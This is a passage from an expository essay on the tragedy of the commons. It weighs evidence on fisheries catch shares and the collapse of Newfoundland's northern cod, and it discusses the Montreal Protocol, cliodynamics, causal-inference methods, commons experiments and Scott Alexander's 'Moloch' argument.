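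Fisheries are one of the few areas in which researchers can count successes and failures together, because catch records for most of the world go back to 1950. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham, 2008) used records for 11,135 fisheries up to 2003 to test whether fisheries did better with *catch shares*. In this system, the authorities limit the total catch and give fishers, communities or cooperatives a fixed share, which they can often sell. Fishers who hold a share no longer have to race one another for fish, and their share becomes more valuable if the stock grows.

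By 2003, 121 of the 11,135 fisheries studied by Costello and his colleagues had catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was less than 10 per cent of its highest recorded catch up to then. About 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, but the rate with catch shares was about half the rate without them. Their first estimate of the difference was 13.7 percentage points. Among 121 fisheries, that is about 17 fewer collapses, so the result depends on far fewer cases than the full 11,135.

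Governments did not assign catch shares at random. Most were in a few places, including Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, where fisheries might have done better anyway. To try to correct for this, Costello and his colleagues looked only at the ecosystems or kinds of fish for which catch shares existed, matched catch-share fisheries with similar fisheries without them, and compared each fishery with its own past. The results were much the same. In the matched comparisons, each extra year of catch shares reduced the chance of collapse by roughly half a percentage point, about enough to cancel the worldwide upward trend in collapses.

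They also calculated that if every fishery had adopted catch shares in 1970, only 9 per cent would have collapsed by 2003. This calculation assumes that catch shares would have worked as well in countries that can barely police their own waters as they did in Iceland.

### Were those fisheries different from the start?

*Tragedy, property rights, and the commons* (Isaksen and Richter, 2018) repeated the analysis with a wider range of quota systems and more than 7,000 fisheries. Countries that adopted quotas were on average richer and more democratic, and protected property better. Their quota fisheries were also less likely to involve species that migrate long distances, which are hard for any one government to manage.

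Costello and his colleagues had described fisheries that adopted catch shares and those that did not as heading towards collapse similarly beforehand. Isaksen and Richter found that the trends had not been parallel, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be biased. The bias could go either way, because some governments introduce catch shares when a fishery is profitable and there is money to share out, while others introduce them to rescue a fishery when the fish have nearly gone.

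After adjusting for income, politics, sea temperature and other differences that changed over time, they still found that quotas reduced the chance of collapse by 7 or 8 percentage points on average. The benefit took about ten years to appear, which makes sense if stocks need time to rebuild. It was larger where fishers could sell their quotas and where property rights were very secure.

Isaksen and Richter also used an indirect method. Some governments favour quotas and use them for forests, water or pollution as well as fish. If that preference affects fish only by making fishing quotas more likely, researchers can use it to separate the effect of the quotas from the state of the stock. This method also suggested that quotas prevent collapse. But a government that runs a working market in pollution permits may also be better at catching illegal fishing boats, in which case the estimated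 effect of quotas would include the effect of better policing.

Catch-share systems also limit the total catch, and that limit may account for most of their effect. In *Do Property Rights Lead to Sustainable Catch Increases?*, Nowlis and van Benthem (2012) objected that the comparison group in the 2008 study included fisheries with no limit. To measure the effect of dividing up the catch, researchers should compare catch-share fisheries with fisheries that have a limit and licences but no shares.

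Nowlis and van Benthem also questioned a related finding that catches roughly tripled in the two decades after catch shares began, following an initial cut of only about 20 per cent. In standard models of fish populations, a typical fishery cannot recover that much after so small a cut. They suggested that governments often improve catch reporting when they introduce catch shares, so some of the increase may be fish that were already being caught but not reported.

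Better reporting could also lower the count of collapses. Suppose a fishery once caught 1,000 tons a year and now catches 150, but its boats report only 90. It counts as collapsed because 90 is less than a tenth of 1,000. If a new quota system makes the boats report their full catch, the fishery no longer counts as collapsed, even if the number of fish hasn't changed.

Errors can also make good management look like failure. If a government closes a fishery early to protect it, the catch falls to zero and the records show a collapse. Costello and his colleagues acknowledged that stock size would be a better measure than catch, but no worldwide data on it existed. They argued that counting too many collapses made their test harder to pass. This is reasonable if the errors are equally common with and without catch shares, but changes in reporting and early closures could make them more common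 in one group than the other.

Studies that used estimates of the fish in the water have found less benefit from catch shares. Isaksen and Richter describe one of 20 stocks, in which the amount of fish rose in some cases after catch shares began, fell in others and hardly changed in the rest. Another study, of 15 North American stocks, found no change in the average amount of fish, though catches became steadier. Such studies have better measurements but cover fewer and richer fisheries, because estimating the size of a stock is expensive. When Isaksen and Richter used these estimates, they found a pattern similar to their main result but had too few stocks to be confident in it.

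Catch shares probably help prevent collapse in countries that can enforce them. There is much weaker evidence that the shares themselves do this, rather than the catch limits and better records that come with them.

### The stocks that somebody has counted

In *Effective Fisheries Management Instrumental in Improving Fish Stock Status*, Ray Hilborn and colleagues (2020) combined scientific assessments of stocks that supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. They found, encouragingly, that on average these stocks were growing and had reached the levels managers aim for. In regions with less developed management, fishing pressure was about three times as high and fish were about half as abundant.

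The average can be on target while many stocks are well below target. The assessed stocks are also a favourable sample, because they are mostly valuable fish in countries that can afford the research. Those countries usually regulate fishing too, so it is hard to separate the effect of regulation from that of wealth.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) covers more of the world. Its latest report, from June 2026, shows that the share of marine stocks fished at sustainable levels fell from 64.5 per cent in 2021 to 62.4 per cent in 2023 (Ozturhan, 2026, *Habitat loss, pollution, climate change among top threats to world fisheries*). This share weights all stocks equally, so a tiny stock of reef fish counts as much as a huge stock of anchovies.

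The sustainable share is higher when stocks are weighted by the amount of fish landed. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC, 2026) reports that 72.6 per cent of landings from assessed stocks came from sustainable ones in 2023, which it calls more encouraging. This figure has also fallen, from 77.2 per cent in FAO's 2025 review (Farming News, *FAO releases the most detailed global assessment of marine fish stocks*). FAO used a new method and added more stocks for the 2026 report, so part of the fall in both the weighted and unweighted figures may come from these changes. MSC also has an interest in the message that good management works, because it certifies well-managed fisheries.

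The FAO figures have gaps too. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) says the FAO report covers about 70 per cent of the world's fisheries, and the rest could easily be in worse condition. A healthy stock also doesn't always reflect good management, since some fish are not worth the cost of catching.

Even with these gaps, the fuller count gives a different picture from the famous collapses. Most of the stocks that FAO monitors are not overfished, although the sea is where Hardin's argument ought to apply best. MSC puts the sustainable share at 89.3 per cent in the Northeast Pacific but 45.7 per cent in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. A researcher who knew only one of these regions would have much the same problem as Geddes's specialists in East Asia.

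The cases should also include tuna. They swim through the waters of many countries and across the high seas, so no single government can protect them. Yet 87 per cent of tuna and similar stocks were sustainable in 2021, and those sustainable stocks supplied 99.3 per cent of the catch. Iiyama, summarising FAO's 2025 review for a Japanese research centre, credits much of this to management plans that fishing countries carry out through regional organisations.

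### A treaty that worked

The best-known success of international coordination is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Companies were making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators and spray cans, and these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the treaty, and countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the substances it controls. According to a UN scientific assessment in 2022, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

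Scientists have had to estimate the disaster that the Montreal Protocol prevented. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. The growth rate is a guess, but scientists understand well how CFCs destroy ozone, so it is unusually easy to believe that the treaty prevented a disaster.

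The Montreal Protocol should count as a success, but it may be weak evidence about harder problems. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, reports American government estimates that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, and about $21 billion in costs. Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion by cutting its own CFCs.

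On those figures, the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it was not in a social dilemma. Poorer countries had less to gain and more reason to hold back, so the richer ones set up a fund to pay their costs. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. It helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals, and that some of them expected to sell the replacements.

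Cheating was also easier to detect than a herder's extra cattle would be, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and scientists can measure them from a distance. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. By 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

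### Can patchy records reveal general laws?

Some scholars hope to find patterns in thousands of years of history, even though the historical records are far worse than those on fish. Peter Turchin, who trained as a zoologist, called this field *cliodynamics*. In *Secular Cycles* (2009), he and Sergey Nefedov used methods from the natural sciences to look for general laws behind the rise and decline of states.

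Bret Devereaux, a historian of ancient Rome, argued against this in *Fireside Friday* (2021). He said physicists can predict how a gas will behave because its molecules are interchangeable, whereas people are not. His example is Temujin, who became Chinggis Khan. Nomads had had the necessary horses and methods of war for about two thousand years, and China had been divided several times, yet nobody had united the whole steppe. Temujin's closest rival was too attached to the old clan hierarchy to have done it. Devereaux thinks a law that cannot predict an event of that size is not general.

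A believer in such laws could answer that they concern probabilities, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn without knowing which. Devereaux replies that events like the Mongol conquests are rare and large enough to overwhelm any pattern, and that history happens only once. This is a serious problem for theories about empires, but it matters much less for theories about village commons, because there were thousands of commons and no single overgrazed pasture changed what happened to all the others.

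Devereaux's other objection is about evidence. Rome is perhaps the best-documented ancient society, but estimates of the population of Roman Italy still range from about 5 million to three or four times that number. Turchin's theory says that states become unstable when too many members of the elite compete for too few positions. Testing this in Rome requires knowing how the size of the elite changed. Devereaux says that historians have only one figure for the equestrians, the top class in the Roman census, and that this figure, from 225 BC, may be wrong. He worries that researchers who expect to find too many elites will assume they existed where evidence is missing.

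The historical record also has gaps left by people who failed. A count of conquerors includes only people who lived long enough to conquer something. Devereaux asks how anyone could know that there was no potential Chinggis Khan in the year 100 who died young in some minor quarrel.

Turchin argued for testing historical theories in *Arise "Cliodynamics"* (2008). He pointed out that scholars have proposed more than two hundred explanations for the fall of Rome and have no agreed way to discard the bad ones. Historians who distrust general laws also generalise, for instance when they say that high taxes or weak rulers bring down states. With a database, the author at least has to list the cases and say how each one counts. Turchin and others have since built one called Seshat, in which researchers record information about hundreds of past societies and can mark entries as uncertain or unknown.

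In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues used Seshat to argue in *Nature* that people began to believe in gods who punish wrongdoing only after their societies had become large and complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues found that the analysis had wrongly treated this belief as absent wherever no evidence about such gods had survived, as in more than half of the entries. Early societies often had no writing, so they appeared to have no such gods simply because they had left no written records. Without that assumption the conclusion no longer held, and Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the article in 2021. They later published a new analysis that they said supported the same view.

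The episode bears out Devereaux's warning about reading conclusions into gaps, but it also supports the case for databases. Beheim's team could find the error because the Seshat researchers had made their data public. If a historian had reached the same conclusion after a lifetime of reading, critics would have found it much harder to work out which gaps in the record the historian had treated as evidence.

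## How can one tell what caused a particular failure?

Records of thousands of fisheries suggest that quotas help on average, but the records cannot show why any one fishery collapsed. The most famous collapse, of the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, is often presented as a tragedy of the commons. Scientists have argued about its causes for more than thirty years. Canada's government left detailed records of what it knew and when, so the case is useful for learning how to tell rival explanations apart.

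### The end of the northern cod

In the century before 1950, fishermen caught about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year without any obvious decline, according to the report of a panel appointed by the Canadian government, *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990). Then large trawlers began fishing the offshore banks where the cod gather to spawn. The catch peaked in 1968 at about 800,000 tonnes. A dozen foreign fleets, led by Portugal, Spain and the Soviet Union, took roughly 690,000 tonnes of this, according to the government scientists Baird, Bishop and Murphy in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*.

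By 1978 the northern cod catch had fallen to about 139,000 tonnes. Quotas had existed since 1973, but they were too high to restrain anyone. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a briefing paper for Canada's parliament, gives the 1974 quota as 657,000 tonnes, when the total catch was 372,000.

On 1 January 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast. On average 3 to 5 per cent of the cod stock was outside that line, so one government now managed almost all of it. Foreign catches fell and the cod began to recover. The quota rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984, and a government task force predicted in 1982 that Canada's share would reach 400,000 by 1987.

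In early 1989 government scientists concluded that they had badly overestimated the stock. Their usual rule for setting quotas now implied a limit of 125,000 tonnes for that year, but the fisheries minister chose 235,000. Boats reported catching 253,000 tonnes in 1989, 219,000 in 1990 and 150,000 in 1991. On 2 July 1992 the government announced a two-year moratorium, which put about 19,000 fishermen and plant workers out of work.

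Emery reports that the spawning stock (the fish old enough to breed) fell from 1.6 million tonnes in the early 1960s to about 400,000 in 1988 and to between 72,000 and 110,000 in 1992. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, put the 1992 figure at 22,000 tonnes.

The moratorium lasted until 2024, although the government allowed some inshore fishing in most years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 70 per cent probability that it is in the department's "healthy zone". In June 2026 the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes (Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026)).

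Some of this improvement comes from a change of definition. The department used to call the stock critical if it was below its average size in the 1980s, but in 2023 it adopted a lower threshold. *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025) reports that this moved the 2021 stock from 52 to 116 per cent of the threshold, although both calculations put the stock at about 400,000 tonnes. Those figures imply an old threshold of roughly 770,000 tonnes, by which the stock would still be critical today.

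Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* argues that the better status does not reflect a meaningful increase in the number of cod. This is a fair criticism of the label, but it is overstated. The department's estimate of the spawning stock has risen by 60 per cent since 2024, and that is probably a real increase even with the estimate's wide margins of error.

### Four explanations

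The textbook explanation is that users raced one another for the fish. This fits the 1960s well, when fleets from many countries fished the same shoals with no effective limit, and any fish a trawler left behind could be caught by its rivals. The race partly continued in the 1980s. Hutchings and Ferguson (2000), in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*, report that inshore catch rates fell by 40 per cent in traps and 75 per cent in gillnets from 1980 to 1991. The fishermen responded by fishing harder and using smaller meshes, and their unreported catches may have tripled.

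Foreign boats also kept fishing just outside the 200-mile line, where Canada estimated that they took 48,900 tonnes in 1991. An international moratorium covered that area, but the European Community refused to accept it while Canada was fishing the same stock inside the line. Harris's panel wanted Canada to consider fishing there too, to make overfishing less profitable for the Europeans.

Unlike Hardin's herders, who had nobody to limit their herds, the northern cod fishery had a national regulator for the fifteen years before the moratorium. From 1988 to 1990, the reported catch exceeded the quotas by 41,000 tonnes in total. The 1989 quota alone was 110,000 tonnes above what the scientists' rule implied. If the catch reports are roughly right, the main problem in those years was the size of the quotas, not boats exceeding them.

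Someone who favours the textbook explanation could reply that the competition had moved from catching fish to persuading the minister to grant larger quotas. A company or town that wins a larger quota keeps the benefit, while everyone who depends on the cod shares the damage. Harris's panel warned that each new fishing licence, processing plant and boat loan added another person who expected enough fish to make it pay. That would still be a social dilemma, but a government cannot solve it simply by announcing a quota, because the competition is over the quota itself.

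Errors in the stock assessment are another explanation. The scientists relied on research surveys and on commercial catch rates (the amount of fish boats catch for a given effort). Catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet had become more efficient. The survey results were always less encouraging. Baird and colleagues admit that the scientists usually picked a figure midway between the two, although they had no justification for that weighting.

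In 1984 and 1985 the surveys found few cod. The water was unusually cold, and the scientists suspected the fish had moved out of reach of the survey. A very high survey result in 1986 seemed to confirm this. In 1987 they estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes, but by 1990 they thought the true figure had been 60 per cent of that. Harris reports that the death rate from fishing had been at least double the intended rate since 1977.

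*Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* explains why catch rates were a bad proxy for the number of fish. Cod gather in dense shoals, and as the stock shrank, fish from emptier areas nearby kept the remaining shoals full. The proportion of survey tows that hit a very dense shoal stayed at about 1.5 per cent until 1992 and then fell to zero. A skipper who could find the shoals would therefore have had good catches until shortly before the stock collapsed.

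There is also political pressure. The minister said in February 1989 that his quota would "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". A year later his successor accepted the basic principles of Harris's report but refused to cut the 1990 quota any further because of the hardship that would cause.

Finally, the environment changed. The winter of 1991 was very cold, and stocks of capelin, the small fish that cod depend on for food, collapsed that year. The government's current model estimates that the natural death rate of adult cod, which covers all deaths not caused by fishing, rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. A rate of *M* leaves a fraction *e*<sup>−*M*</sup> of the fish alive after a year, so about 18 per cent die each year at the commonly assumed rate of 0.2 and about 92 per cent at 2.5.

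### Evidence that an explanation can fail

To choose between explanations like these, historians and political scientists use *process tracing*. They work out what evidence should be in the record if each explanation were true, then look for it. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) describes two especially useful kinds of test.

A *hoop test* is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible. If a murder took place in Halifax, the suspect must have been in Halifax to be guilty. Passing proves little, because many innocent people were there too. A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the explanation were true, such as the suspect standing over the body with the weapon. Such evidence strongly supports guilt, but most murderers leave none, so its absence does not clear the suspect.

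If errors in the assessment were the only problem, the quota should have fallen to about 125,000 tonnes once the scientists found the mistake. It did not, so this explanation fails a hoop test. Errors can explain why quotas were too high until 1988, but something else must explain the 1989 quota.

The minister's announcement is nearly conclusive evidence of political pressure, since a minister who was ignoring jobs would be unlikely to give them as a reason. But it shows only that jobs influenced the quota, not that the quota then destroyed the stock. Most explanations of historical failures are causal chains like this one, and strong evidence for one link is easy to mistake for evidence of the whole chain.

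Some people blamed the collapse of Canadian cod on a shortage of young fish. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse*, studied six cod populations that had collapsed by 1993. They compared the generations that should have been doing most of the spawning with earlier ones, and detected no difference in the number of young. This result counts against the explanation only because they also checked that they would almost certainly have detected a fall of 20 per cent. Without that check, their data might have been too poor to show a shortage.

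Baird and colleagues, however, had blamed the decline of the late 1980s on two very small generations of cod, born in 1983 and 1984. Myers and colleagues suggest why estimates could differ so much. If crews threw small cod overboard, those fish would be missing from the catch records, and a scientist who reconstructed the stock from those records would conclude that few young fish had existed. In all six populations, young fish died at higher rates when fishing pressure on adults was high, as one would expect if crews were discarding small cod.

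Cold water alone also explains the collapse poorly. Myers and Cadigan cite research showing that the ice and cold of 1991 were not unusual by the standards of 1800 to 1950, when the stock supported catches of about 200,000 tonnes a year. If one such winter could destroy the cod, an earlier one should have done so. But cold might have been more dangerous to a stock that was already small and short of capelin, and the older records don't provide a test of that.

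Overfishing passes its own hoop test. Myers and Cadigan estimate that fishing death rates for older cod were above 1 in 1989 and 1990, and at that rate fishing alone would kill more than 60 per cent of them in a year. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman) compares 20 cod stocks and finds that fishing death rates were also very high in the years before each stock's collapse. Passing the test does not show whether fishing was enough to cause the collapse by itself.

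### Putting numbers on the evidence

Few tests are as clear-cut as the murder examples, and most evidence only makes an explanation somewhat more or less likely. Bayes's rule gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely someone thought an explanation was, compared with its rival, before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding that evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the rival is true. In a smoking-gun test, the evidence is very unlikely if the rival is true, so finding it gives a very large ratio. Failing a hoop test gives a ratio close to zero.

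Overfishing alone may have been enough to collapse the stock, or the collapse may also have required an unusual rise in natural deaths. One piece of evidence comes from Myers and Cadigan, who tested whether natural deaths had jumped in the winter of 1991. Earlier analyses had found a large jump, but they assumed that survey errors for fish of different ages were unrelated. In practice, a survey that catches too many three-year-olds usually also catches too many four-year-olds. When Myers and Cadigan allowed for this, they found no significant jump.

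Suppose, for illustration, that they had a 60 per cent chance of finding no jump in natural deaths if overfishing alone was enough to cause the collapse, and a 30 per cent chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 2. Neither probability is near 0 or 100 per cent, because the method could miss a real jump and because natural deaths could have risen even if overfishing alone was enough.

The other piece of evidence is that capelin collapsed shortly before the cod did. Regular, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, found that natural deaths among cod, especially older ones, rise when capelin are scarce, and they think hunger may have contributed to the cod's collapse. Suppose this timing had a 20 per cent chance of occurring if overfishing alone was enough and a 60 per cent chance if it was not, giving a ratio of one-third.

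Someone who began with even odds that overfishing alone was enough now has odds of 1 × 2 × 1/3, or 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40 per cent. The table shows how much the answer changes with other invented numbers.

| Reader | Prior odds | Ratio for the missing jump | Ratio for the capelin | Chance that overfishing alone was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with even odds | 1 to 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 40% |
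| Trusts the 1994 test more and thinks the capelin matter less | 1 to 1 | 4 | 2/3 | 73% |
| Starts out suspecting overfishing | 3 to 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 67% |

These numbers rest on guesses and are not findings about cod. Reasonable guesses give results from 40 to 73 per cent, so the calculation should not settle the matter, but it does help people see where they disagree. The first two readers should discuss how reliable the 1994 test was, while the first and third should compare what they knew about overfishing before they saw either piece of evidence.

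It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Multiplying the ratios is safe only if the second is calculated assuming the first piece of evidence. If both results had come from the same faulty survey, for example, the second would add much less than its ratio implies.

The high death rate in the government's current model is further evidence for the rival. Myers and Cadigan also found a lasting rise in natural deaths after 1991 when they added data for 1993, but they distrusted this result because the catch records for that year were poor and the survey had found no cod older than eight. In *Northern cod recruitment before, during and after collapse*, Shelton and Stansbury could not reconcile the survey and catch figures for these years under standard assumptions, so they had to allow for extra, unaccounted-for deaths in the early 1990s. Those fish may have starved, or crews may have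 caught them without reporting them.

Deaths in 1993 and 1994 can help explain why the stock kept shrinking until 1995, but they cannot explain why it was already so small when the government closed the fishery in July 1992.

### Would a smaller quota have saved the cod?

A claim that something caused a failure usually implies a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened without it. If the 1989 quota caused the collapse, then a lower quota should have prevented it. Oceans North's *Will Northern Cod's Past Also Be Its Future* (2019) raises the question of what would have happened if the minister had chosen 125,000 tonnes, and says that hardly anyone has studied it.

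The question is hard to answer because the benefit of a lower quota depends on the same disputed natural death rate as the rest of the argument. If boats had caught 125,000 tonnes a year from 1989 to 1991, they would have taken 247,000 tonnes less in total than they reported. By a rough calculation that ignores growth and breeding, about 202,000 tonnes of those fish would have survived another year at a natural death rate of 0.2, but only about 20,000 tonnes at the peak rate of 2.5.

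Even so, this is a fairly credible counterfactual. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), advised historians to change as little of the past as possible. The minister already had the figure of 125,000 tonnes, so the historian has to change only one decision. The historian should still ask how other people would have responded. With a much smaller quota, for example, crews might have hidden more of their catch.

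*The collapse of North Atlantic Cod* (2015), an economist's post on the blog Pannell Discussions, describes a 2009 modelling study of a more ambitious counterfactual. Quentin Grafton and colleagues found that a reserve protecting about 40 per cent of the cod from fishing would have prevented the crash. That may be right about the fish, but it requires a much larger change to history, because a government that would not halve the quota to save the stock would have had to close a large part of the fishing grounds.

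Counterfactuals are most convincing when something close to them happened somewhere else. Scotland did not adopt England's waiting-time targets, so researchers could use it to get some idea of what English hospitals would have done without them. The collapse of Newfoundland's northern cod has no comparison this close. The other Canadian cod populations that collapsed had the same fisheries department and had also been through cold years, so comparing them with the northern cod cannot easily separate the effects of bad management from those of the cold.

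The question "would it still have collapsed?" can also mislead if a failure had more than one sufficient cause. Suppose that overfishing and hunger were each enough to destroy the stock. Removing only one of them would not have saved it, so someone who removed one cause at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. In such cases it is best to ask what would have happened if both had been absent.

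### Knowing how the story ends

People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory an average chance of about 34 per cent. Those he told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent.

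When Fischhoff told other groups that the Gurkhas had won, they too raised their estimates of a Gurkha victory. In later experiments he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still could not ignore it.

The evidence available at the time was mixed, though the cod assessments look careless to anyone who knows about the 1992 moratorium. The inshore catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, but was back at 113,000 in 1990. Harris's panel criticised the scientists for overconfidence but acknowledged that this criticism was a product of hindsight. In February 1990, less than two and a half years before the moratorium, the panel itself wrote that there was no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

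Hindsight bias does not excuse every mistake, though. Historians can guard against it by relying on documents from before the outcome, and some of these contain warnings. According to a chronology from Memorial University Libraries, the inshore fishermen's association sponsored a report on the government's cod calculations in December 1986. Harris's panel thought scientists less committed to their strategy might have taken the fishermen's growing scepticism more seriously. To judge how much notice the scientists should have taken, a historian would also need to know how often fishermen had raised false alarms.

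The case is much clearer by January 1989, when the scientists had found their mistake and the minister had their new figure. We can say without hindsight that he was accepting a risk with the stock, although he may not have known how large the risk was.

### Running a commons in a laboratory

Experimenters can create a small commons and change its rules one at a time, though they can't test how the 1980s would have gone under a different minister. *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, reports the best-known experiments of this kind.

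In each round, eight students divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 per token, and a shared resource. If the group put a total of *X* tokens into the resource, each of those tokens earned 23 − *X*/4. The first few tokens were very profitable, but each additional token reduced the return on all the others.

Compared with the safe investment, the group's total gain from the resource was 18*X* − *X*²/4, where *X* is the total number of tokens the group invested in it. The gain is highest, at 324, when the group invests 36 tokens. But a student who thinks only of her own earnings will, like Hardin's herders, keep investing after the total passes 36. If all eight students do this, each invests 8 tokens, the total is 64, and the group gains only 128, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

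The researchers then varied whether the students could talk and whether they could pay a fee to fine one another. These are the average results when each student had 25 tokens per round.

| Rules | Share of the maximum gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 21% | – |
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | – |
| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
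| One discussion, with fines that the group chose to adopt | 93% | 90% |

Without communication, the students did even worse than the theory of selfish players predicts. Talking helped a great deal, although nobody could enforce a promise and each student could still gain by breaking one. This fits Dawes's hypothesis about when people cooperate, since discussion lets them work out the best total and learn whether the others intend to keep to it.

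When the students could not talk, they spent so much on fining one another that the group ended up worse off than without fines. Groups that agreed on a plan and chose their own fines hardly needed to use them. This fits Ostrom's design principles, but the evidence is limited because only a few groups chose fines, and they may have been more cooperative than the others from the start.

### From the laboratory to forests and fishing boats

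Students who share tokens well in an experiment might still overfish a bay. Some researchers have therefore run such experiments with people who depend on a real commons, and compared their choices with how they treat that commons.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld studied 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. They used a game with real money to identify *conditional cooperators*, people who contribute more when they expect others to do the same. Groups with more of these people had healthier forests, and conditional cooperators also spent more time patrolling against illegal use. But "Explain" in the title is a little too strong, because success might also produce conditional cooperators, if living in a well-run forest teaches people to expect cooperation.

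Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt did a similar study of Brazilian fishermen (*A Field Study on Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons*, 2011). Fishermen who were more cooperative in an experiment, and those who were more willing to wait for a larger payment, used nets and traps with larger holes, which let young animals escape. Newfoundland's inshore fishermen, by contrast, switched to smaller meshes in the 1980s. A fisherman's choice of mesh therefore seems to depend partly on how cooperative and patient he is, as well as on the rules he works under.

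These experiments make some steps in the causal explanation of the northern cod's collapse more believable. They show that people can overuse a shared resource even when they understand the payoffs, and that letting them talk and agree on rules can reduce the overuse. They cannot show how much of the collapse resulted from such behaviour.

The laboratory experiments also leave out most of what made Newfoundland difficult. The students knew exactly how each token would affect the resource, while the government's scientists were wrong about the size of the stock for years. The return on tokens did not depend on how the group had behaved in earlier rounds, whereas a cod caught this year cannot breed next year. The experimenters or the players set the rules in the laboratory, but Newfoundland's quotas came from a minister who had to answer to thousands of people with boats to pay for. No student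 had to decide whether to keep to a limit when doing so would close the only factory in town.

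## Are coordination failure and proxy failure one phenomenon?

Both kinds of failure contributed to the decline of the northern cod. Boats and towns competed for quotas that were too large in total, and many might have accepted smaller ones if everyone else had. Government scientists used catch rates as a proxy for the number of fish, although skippers earned more by raising their catch rates and kept finding ways to do it. Some writers see two separate problems in cases like this, while others think one underlying process produces both.

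Whether coordination failure and proxy failure are one phenomenon affects how much evidence the historical cases provide. If they are, a ruined pasture and a falsified Soviet report are both evidence for it, and a catalogue with 20 cases of each type contains 40 relevant cases. If they are separate, the same catalogue contains only 20 cases relevant to each, and the ruined pastures are not evidence about how targets fail.

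### Competition as an optimiser

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known case for treating competition itself as an optimiser. He calls any competition that makes people give up things they value "Moloch", after the god to whom parents in the Bible sacrifice their children.

Suppose people compete for something, which he calls X, and one of them finds a way to get more X by sacrificing something else, such as leisure, honesty or clean water. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, while the rest fall behind or go out of business. Once all the remaining competitors have made the sacrifice, nobody has an advantage any more, but they have all lost what they gave up. Then somebody finds the next thing to sacrifice, and the process repeats until there is nothing left to trade away.

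One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1 a month, so when all the farms pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farmer installs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they copy him until all the income is gone. Switching off gains a farmer $299 whatever the others do, so this is a social dilemma in Dawes's sense.

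Alexander's invented examples include the lake, an island where rats breed until they run short of food, and a society in which people give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day because the others would kill anyone who stopped. His historical or present-day examples include the spread of farming, arms races, sweatshops and governments that cut taxes to attract business. He describes these real cases only briefly, so they illustrate his argument without testing it.

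The fish farmers' case ends differently from the call centre's, although the two seem alike if competition is an optimiser and X is its apparent proxy. The call-centre agents raised the number of closed calls to 90 a day while the service got worse. The farmers competed for money, which was a perfectly good measure of what they wanted, and ended up with none.

A defender could reply that competition rewards a farm for earning more than its neighbours. If the poorest farms close first, a farm that earns $999 will outlast neighbours that earn $699, and relative income is a terrible proxy for the prosperity of the whole lake. The lake is then a kind of proxy failure, but only if competition was meant to make the lake prosperous. Nobody gave competition that goal, whereas the call centre's owner chose closed calls to stand for solved problems.

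### How selfish do the farmers have to be?

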